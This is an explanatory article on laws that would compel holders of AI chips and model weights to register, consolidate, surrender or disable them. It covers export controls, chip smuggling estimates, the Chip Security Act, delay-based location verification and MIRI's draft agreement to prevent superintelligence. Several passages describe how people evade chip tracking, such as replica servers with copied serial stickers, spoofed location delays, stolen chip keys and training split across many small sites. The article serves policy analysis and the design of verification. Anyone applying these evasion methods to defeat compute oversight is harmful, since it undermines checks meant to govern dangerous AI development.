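# Compelled surrender and registration of restricted AI chips and model weights

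## What would be registered or surrendered, and who holds it

Under compelled registration and surrender, a law would require people and firms that already hold AI chips or trained AI models to report them to an authority, hand them over, move them, disable them or erase them. Most existing law on AI hardware instead governs who may buy or ship a chip, and it rarely applies to chips that someone already owns.

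An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones.

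Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that make up a trained model. Developers store them as files, which anyone with access can copy. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the leading openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The United States restricts chip exports mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, which has military as well as civilian uses. Barnett is instead concerned that AI itself could become dangerous, so that states may want to slow or stop its development. Chips matter to him because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Controlling large stocks of chips can therefore prevent a model from being created,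 but is much less effective once the weights exist.

### Counting chips

AI chips differ so much in computing capacity that analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

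US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

Neither unit determines which chips a law should cover. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. They base their limit on total capacity instead, setting it at 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster, with a matching cap on memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

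Even with a limit this low, regulators would still have to consider consumer hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that to verify how people use even tens of AI chips, an authority would have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling 100 high-end gaming GPUs. There is also no natural place to set the limit, since a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time.

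### Sales, stock and the duties of a holder

A seller who needs an export licence has to apply to the authority, which can block the export by refusing. Someone who bought a server in 2023 has no need to contact the authority, so the authority has to find out that the server exists, tell its owner what to do and notice if the owner does nothing. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new production, which comes from a handful of plants, than to track chips that vendors have already sold and distributed.

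Scher and colleagues argue that older chips still matter because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. This seems right if the aim is to prevent any large secret training run. It has less force if the aim is only to keep a rival some years behind, because older chips make up a shrinking share of computing power and drop out of the most demanding work. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

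Suppose a government wants to reach existing stock, including three servers with eight H100s each that a university laboratory owns and has used to train a model. Registration requires the laboratory to tell the authority how many chips it has, of what type and at what address, but lets it go on using them. Surrender requires it to hand over the servers to a state warehouse or an approved custodian, and it may or may not remain their legal owner. Consolidation moves the servers to a declared and monitored data centre, where the laboratory can keep title and log in remotely. Disabling makes the chips unusable, temporarily or permanently, and can be done on site by locking or destroying them. Deletion requires the laboratory to erase the model's weights and every backup.

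A government can soften any of these duties. During an amnesty, holders can come forward without being punished for possession. In a buyback, the state pays people for what they hand in. The buyback is compulsory if keeping the item becomes an offence, and voluntary otherwise. Grandfathering lets people keep what they lawfully acquired before a ban, usually on condition that they register it.

### Who holds the chips

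Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Customs records suggest that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An American law could therefore, in principle, apply to most of the world's stock without help from any other country.

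The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their computing capacity from cloud companies. Some data centres belong to joint ventures, and some clusters serve as collateral for loans. A statute that placed a duty on "the holder" would have to define that as the company with legal title, the operator of the building or the tenant whose model is running. For registration this is mostly a drafting problem, since the law could require all of them to register. Surrender is harder because a lender may have a claim on the servers the state wants to take.

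There is less evidence about where AI chips are located than about who owns them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in large installations, with some going to individuals and small research groups. Barnett likewise writes that most chips, weighted by performance, are concentrated in relatively few large data centres. The Pilz study's coverage has gaps, partly because companies such as Google deploy their chips internally and have little reason to publish details of more than a few sites.

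Large sites are also easier to find. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, given its size and power draw, and think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At 700 watts each, sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, which would probably attract no attention in an office building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is less optimistic about states, judging that a government that already had the chips could likely hide clusters of 5,000, since many ordinary data centres have enough power to host them. These are all informed guesses that nobody has tested by hiding a cluster and sending people to look for it.

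Estimates of how many small clusters exist also rely on inference. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are very large and many are small, and fit it to the data from Pilz and colleagues. On that assumption, an authority would secure most of the chips quickly and spend most of its time on the remaining clusters. The distribution is plausible, but the data describe supercomputers, so the number of clusters with 20 or 50 chips is an extrapolation.

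Public estimates of the total are also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation. (The similar figure of 20 million given earlier counts physical chips.) A significant minority of the total is assigned to a residual category of "Other" owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that in April 2026 the institute found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from that category, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error is larger than the central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. An authority with access to vendors' sales records would produce a better estimate than outside analysts can.

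### Chips outside the records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of capacity smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That amount would be about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. For diversion, meaning chips that leave the legitimate supply chain, the analysts gathered allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They adjusted this total down for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have reached China, and up for undetected smuggling. For resale inside China, they multiplied the estimated number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the estimated volume of each (204 to 12,000 chips a year), and added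 an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. For both estimates, they ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs. The median result was about 530,000 for diversion and about 700,000 for resale, and the published figure is a weighted blend of the two estimates.

The weakest input is the detection rate. The analysts assume that about a quarter of diverted capacity is detected, with a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%), based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. No comparable figure exists for chips. The documented core is also narrower than the number of cases suggests. Two sets of allegations, about employees of the server maker Supermicro and about the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000. US prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of chips, but the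 indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. The Megaspeed figure rests on press reports of a gap between the roughly 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Blending also narrows the final range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and this narrowing is fully justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS numbers on dealers. Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion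 of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It therefore seems well established that a large unrecorded stock exists, though its size is uncertain by a factor of five.

An American surrender order would have no force over people who hold export-controlled chips in China, where selling them is not illegal. Only the Chinese government could compel those holders to come forward.

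### The law in late 2026

No government appears to have ordered private holders to surrender AI chips as of early December 2026. The existing restrictions are export controls, which the United States has changed repeatedly since it first restricted advanced AI chips broadly in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. By the autumn, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed licences for advanced GPUs bound for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever those companies operated.

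A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, comes closer to covering chips already in place. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That provision does not require operators who ignore the deadline to give up chips they already have.

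The law on model weights, by contrast, has loosened. The same rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this includes the export control on certain model weights. The government had never enforced that control.

Malaysia may come closest to having a national register. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The outlet is minor, and its brief account does not make clear whether the requirement would cover chips imported before the announcement.

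Proposals for the existing stock of chips fall into four groups. Supporters of a compulsory register would let owners keep their chips but require them to report what they have and where. This duty is broader than the one in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, which would require location checks on exported chips. Supporters of consolidation, including Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in their draft agreement, would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored facilities, because inspectors cannot verify the use of chips they cannot reach. Others would disable chips where they are, because they think moving them takes too long or that nobody can trust the monitoring afterwards. Opponents of compulsion would keep to sales controls and voluntary reporting, because they expect the harm from forced measures, including expense,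 lost liberty and evasion, to outweigh the gain in safety.

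## The case for a compulsory register of chips

A compulsory register would take less from owners than any other form of compulsion, because they would keep their chips. Supporters think a government needs the information in a register before it can do anything else about AI hardware. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in 2024 that US officials could use a register to catch smuggling and to see how much computing power the main AI organisations have. Officials could also base later rules on the register, such as a cap on the computing power available to certain organisations. The group expected little harm to innovation, since registration alone forbids nothing. It conceded that a register would make restrictive policies easier to adopt. This is one reason opponents, who fear that registration leads to confiscation, reject the idea.

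Supporters of international limits on AI want a register for a different reason. The approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to locate AI chips at one point in time, through owners' reports and physical inspections, and then keep them under watch. Security cameras can show that nobody has removed a chip from a building, but this is of little use unless inspectors knew which chips were there to begin with.

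*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that AI chips carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders how the owner has used the chip. Existing chips lack this processor, and someone could stockpile them to train a prohibited model. The paper therefore also proposes an international registry of chip factories, data centres and AI chips, including existing ones.

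### How a register would work

Convergence Analysis would start with the companies that sell the chips. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024, so the government could register most new chips by dealing with two or three firms. Most other designers rent out access to their chips rather than sell them. A law that required a report only at each sale would miss those chips, so designers would have to register every chip made for them, including the ones they keep.

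Chips become harder to track after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a few large distributors supplying many small resellers around the world. A register would probably need both the seller and the buyer to report each transfer, so that the authority can tell when one of them fails to report. Congress could simply require this within the United States. Abroad, Convergence Analysis proposes expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the US control some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and threatening to cut off future chips to companies that don't report. It expects substantial objections from US allies.

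For chips already in use, the manufacturer may know the first buyer but not the current owner, so the law would also have to require holders to declare their chips by a deadline. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has quantities and end users from export licences and filings. Those records show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it has now, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres with "validated end user" status are an exception, as they must keep such logs and report twice a year. A register would extend roughly that duty to everyone above the size threshold.

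The right threshold depends on what the register is for. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still have small amounts of unregistered computing power, and doubt that this would prevent governments from controlling the most powerful models. They also think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. Their view seems reasonable if the concern is training, but is less reassuring if the concern is people fine-tuning or running a dangerous model, because any threshold that exempts hobbyists would miss that activity.

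Each entry would need at least the chip's serial number, type, address and owner. Owners would update the entry when they sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Scrapping needs particular care because an owner could easily claim that a missing chip had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, an owner of 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so one who reported 200 failures would need to explain why. The figure comes from a single site and does not cover working chips that are retired because they are outdated. For those, the authority could ask for a recycler's certificate listing the serial numbers.

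Penalties would have to distinguish between a late update and a deliberate false declaration. If the two carried the same punishment, an owner who had missed the deadline would have a reason to stay hidden.

### Registering data centres

A government could also register buildings, for example every data centre that draws more than one megawatt. About 1,400 H100s would draw that much, or perhaps 1,000 with cooling and the rest of the servers included. Power companies know which customers use this much electricity, so the authority could check their records for unregistered sites. Electricity use alone would not show which sites had AI chips, so operators would also have to declare any they had, much as Malaysia plans to require.

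Owners can avoid a power trigger by keeping each site below it. Someone with 3,000 H100s could divide them among four buildings, and advances in distributed training are making it easier to train a model across separate sites. This is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres, though it proposes monitoring both. A register of large sites would probably be quicker to set up, and it would cover the biggest holders while officials worked out the details of a chip register.

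### Comparing sales records with declarations

Owners' declarations are more useful if the authority can check them against a second source. For example, a manufacturer's records might show 10,000 chips sold to American customers and distributors, while American holders declare 9,300 of its chips by the deadline. Only 9,200 of the declared serial numbers match the manufacturer's list, because the other 100 belong to second-hand chips that were originally sold abroad and imported by their present owners. So 800 of the original 10,000 are missing, 100 more than a comparison of totals would show.

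The authority then looks for ordinary explanations. Export filings show that owners lawfully shipped 350 of the missing chips abroad, and distributors have another 200 unsold in their warehouses. Repair centres and recyclers have records of 90 more, the number expected for 10,000 chips over two years at the supercomputing centre's failure rate. That leaves 160 chips unexplained, enough to fill 20 eight-chip servers.

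At this point the authority has 160 serial numbers and the last known buyer of each chip, which is a good start for an investigation. It does not know where the chips are or whether anyone has done anything wrong. Some may have gone to China, and others may have been thrown away when a start-up went bankrupt. If the law exempts clusters of 16 chips or fewer, all 160 could belong to small owners who had no duty to declare them. This suggests that sellers should report every chip, even if only larger holders have to file declarations.

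A gap of zero also would not prove that all the chips were present, because an owner could declare chips it had already passed to a smuggler. In the Supermicro case, according to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the defendants allegedly replaced equipment they had shipped to China with non-working replica servers that had copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

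Even a large gap in a company's GPU numbers can remain in dispute. Since the press reported one at Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS check whether exported chips are still where they should be by picking random serial numbers from a central register and requiring the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. If a fraction *f* of an owner's declared chips is missing, the probability that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If an owner has sold off 10% of its chips, 20 requests would have an 88% chance of including a missing one. If only 1% are missing, 20 requests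 would have an 18% chance, and BIS would need about 230 requests for a 90% chance.

These odds assume that the owner cannot retrieve a missing chip in time or send a convincing fake, so embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and switched serial numbers. The method also works only for chips on the register, and the best evidence on whether owners would declare their chips comes from firearm registers.

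### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon have a partial register of exported chips. The Chip Security Act began as a House bill in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report any credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

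The bill's sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, later softened it. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, gives Commerce a year and allows on-site audits or periodic statements from a trusted company instead of electronic location checks. The duty to report diversion becomes a provision that Commerce "may include" in its final rule. The 2025 bill would also have required Commerce to study ways of altering how smuggled chips function, but the 2026 text does not direct it to require anything like a kill switch, leaving remote disabling to other proposals.

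Both versions allow Commerce to keep a record of covered chips with the location and current end user of each. The 2026 text would let Commerce demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or exporting the chips, and treat a refusal as a violation of export control law. But the text does not require Commerce to create the record, and it imposes no duties for chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

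Its reach over chips already abroad also looks limited. Commerce could verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, but the duty to supply information applies to chips "being exported", re-exported or transferred. That duty would not seem to cover a server that had been in a Malaysian data centre since 2023 until somebody sold it. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

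The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing anonymous sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet voted on the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline survives, Commerce would have to issue its final rule around the end of 2027.

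### What location verification can show

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. In the method Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China.

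A slow reply reveals much less, because the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a congested or roundabout connection, and an owner can add delay on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could use private high-speed cables to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, or take over a landmark server and falsify the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the chip's key as the main security problem, since it would allow someone to fake the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald would place many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and register each chip at a specific location. A register makes location checks more useful because the authority knows which chips should reply and from where.

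The method works only once an operator has installed a chip and connected it to a network. It cannot detect diversion while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Companies and lawmakers have disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had no written record of this, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

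Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a large trial, but it includes only about 0.5% of the AI chips that the main designers had shipped by late 2025.

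Older chips may be a particular problem. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. More work may fix this, since Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of delay-based verification that worked on H100s. Until such a system is ready, a register would have to rely on paperwork and inspections for much of the existing stock.

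### Privacy and cost

A complete list of AI chips and their addresses would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, and competitors could use it to infer one another's plans. Supporters can answer part of this objection by proposing limits on access. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can already consult the government's database of export filings, which is closed to the public for commercial and national-security reasons. The government could also close a chip register to the public and publish only national totals.

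The objection is stronger against monitoring software than against a register. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, chip utilisation and memory traffic. Such data could reveal something about an owner's work. Nvidia responds that customers install the software themselves and can audit it, and that it cannot switch chips off. A register needs none of that data, but its own contents could still be stolen. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's technology as outdated, which adds to this concern.

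The electronic part of the system looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that delay-based verification would cost under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the higher annual figure is less than a dollar per chip across 20 million chips. Large data centres should find the paperwork manageable, since they need an inventory of their equipment anyway. A university laboratory with three servers would spend more time per chip, which is an argument for a short form and a generous deadline.

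Checking the declarations would cost much more. On-site inspections take a lot of labour, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for BIS in 2027 would fully make up for its lack of resources. They therefore propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Convergence Analysis noted in 2024 that a president could order BIS to create a register but would typically need Congress to pay for it. Without that money, BIS could collect declarations that nobody had time to verify.

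Even a well-funded register would not record how owners use their chips. This matters less for export controls, which mostly concern where chips are and who has them, although a Chinese company can still rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. It matters a great deal for an agreement to limit AI development, because a company could register every chip it owned and then use them all to train a prohibited model.

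## The case for moving chips into monitored facilities

Supporters of consolidation want all but the smallest groups of chips in monitored facilities, so that inspectors can check how owners use them.

The most detailed plan for doing this with existing chips is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They released it in November 2025, have since revised it, and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The United States, China and any other members would agree to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members could keep using most existing models but could not train large new ones.

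The draft measures training in FLOP, the arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and members would ban runs above 10²⁴. That limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, so the ban would cover work that large AI companies now do routinely.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their plan for the chips is still worth examining, because any government that tried to collect existing hardware would face many of the same practical problems.

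### Why the chips would have to move

Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access because they do not trust monitoring that runs on today's chips. Manufacturers could add monitoring by updating a chip's firmware, the software that controls its basic functions, but owners could decline the update. A government could probably also defeat the security of current chips. Bundling the monitoring with essential security patches would persuade some owners to install it, but very few of those planning to train a model in secret.

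Better monitoring technology might eventually make the move unnecessary. Scher and colleagues, drawing on other researchers' estimates from 2024, expect that monitoring able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Fitting the technology to older chips could take another year or two, if authorities already knew where those chips were. Until then, they see consolidation as the only feasible alternative to destroying the existing stock.

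Recent progress has weakened this argument only slightly. Even if Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reliably reported that a chip in Singapore was busy, the report would not show whether the chip was training a new model or running an old one.

At a monitored site, inspectors could watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what work the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of it to see whether the results matched. The coalition could also restrict the connections between chips to hinder large-scale training, which usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors still could not verify how an operator was using its chips, the operator would have to switch them off.

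Moving the chips is only a first step. Barnett warns that someone may find a way to fool the monitoring, and that even a strong suspicion of this could destroy trust between rival states. The states might then have to switch off chips that were doing useful, permitted work.

Voluntary participation would be easier politically, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it would provide enough assurance. Some owners would refuse, and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of holding chips back. This objection is strongest for an agreement between rivals, since a government that only wanted to know more about its own AI industry could tolerate some missing chips.

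### Why the limit is 16 chips

The duty to consolidate would apply to any "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a group of chips above the 16-H100 limit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected fast enough, or work together over a network.

The limit follows from the caps on training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At half that speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could reach 10²² FLOP, where training requires approval, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is banned.

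The same calculation is less reassuring for existing models. The draft separately bans post-training, or further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP, and sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. The cluster's limited memory would make this difficult with the largest models, but people could do it with smaller ones whose weights are already public.

MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The laboratory in the earlier example, with three eight-chip servers, would be just above the threshold, and the draft lists that configuration as a covered cluster.

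A limit of 64 H100s instead of 16 would let an unmonitored cluster exceed the training ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Some people may still find the lower limit needlessly strict. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years, and they caused no catastrophe. A limit of 64 might therefore seem safe enough, and it would leave many more laboratories alone. This disagreement is about the training ban, since anyone who would allow larger training runs could also allow larger unmonitored clusters.

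A more serious problem is that the limit becomes less protective over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of 60 a year. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training for this reason. It was first published a year ago, so if the trend has continued, a government that adopted the 16-chip limit now would get much less protection than its designers intended. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight, which would cover any laboratory with two standard servers.

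Someone could also try to stay below the limit at every site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an evader who collects thousands of GPUs, divides them into small groups and trains one model across all of them over the internet. The original draft already prohibited this, but an inspector who found a single group would have seen nothing obviously illegal. MIRI therefore added the memory cap, which reduces the number of chips an evader can put in each group.

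MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and requires five times as many sites, for a total of tens of thousands. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. The more general point, that a secret involving technicians at thousands of sites would be hard to keep, is easier to believe.

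### What owners and governments would have to do

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member government would have to find every covered cluster in its territory and bring it into a declared facility. It would also send a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that coordinates the agreement. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. Each government would have to update its register at least every 90 days.

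Under consolidation, a large company would usually keep its chips in its own data centre, and inspectors would come there. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place if the operator could install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move their chips. The draft has no explicit rule for sizes in between, but the decision would presumably depend on whether inspectors could secure the building. Inspectors would also need to reach the site quickly, perhaps within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The technical body could order a country to merge its sites if there were too many to monitor.

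The university laboratory would still own its three servers but could use them only remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. The comparison is fair for most researchers, but less so for a laboratory that experiments on the hardware itself or has promised to keep patients' data on its own premises.

Moving one server to another building would not exempt the laboratory from the duty. The draft forbids splitting a cluster to bring it below the limit, and selling a server for that purpose would seem to break the same rule. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for the technical body to approve it, and inspectors could watch the move. Read literally, these requirements would apply even to the sale of one second-hand chip, although the commentary suggests that the drafters do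 not want to register every small sale.

Owners would have to treat broken chips as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction, and could not salvage parts without permission. This would stop owners from falsely claiming to have scrapped chips, but it would create ongoing work. At the American supercomputing centre's annual failure rate of 0.45%, a world stock of 20 million chips would produce about 90,000 broken ones a year.

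The draft provides for actual surrender only when a country breaks or leaves the agreement. MIRI lists giving up AI hardware among the measures that members might impose after a confirmed violation. A country that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either permanently disable its covered clusters or send them to a place approved by the remaining leading members.

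Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could centralise chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. They do not work out how much the government would owe an owner who kept both title and remote access.

### Deadlines by cluster size

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because they could break the training ban fastest and are the easiest to find. The table below shows how long the smallest cluster in each size range would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and which tools Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of that size.

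| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Tools rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellite and aerial images |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, payment and storage schemes, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
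| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reports, payment and storage schemes, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

On the first day, officials and international inspectors would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Over the next nine days they would follow up vendors' sales records and interview people who build and maintain data centres. They would also visit places with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had secretly converted them into data centres. By Day 100 the search would have reached start-ups and research organisations, and inspectors would be accompanying the main shipments of chips to their new sites.

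As clusters get smaller, the authority has to rely more on owners' cooperation and police work. Officers might, for example, pose as buyers or sellers to catch people trading unmonitored chips.

These ratings are the drafters' own judgements, and at least one is puzzling. They rate sales records as very useful at every cluster size for foreign governments checking a country's declarations, but only somewhat useful to that country's own authorities for clusters of 100 or fewer, even though foreign inspectors might see only a sample of the records. Perhaps this is because foreign governments would mainly be looking for a secret state project, which would need to buy chips in bulk.

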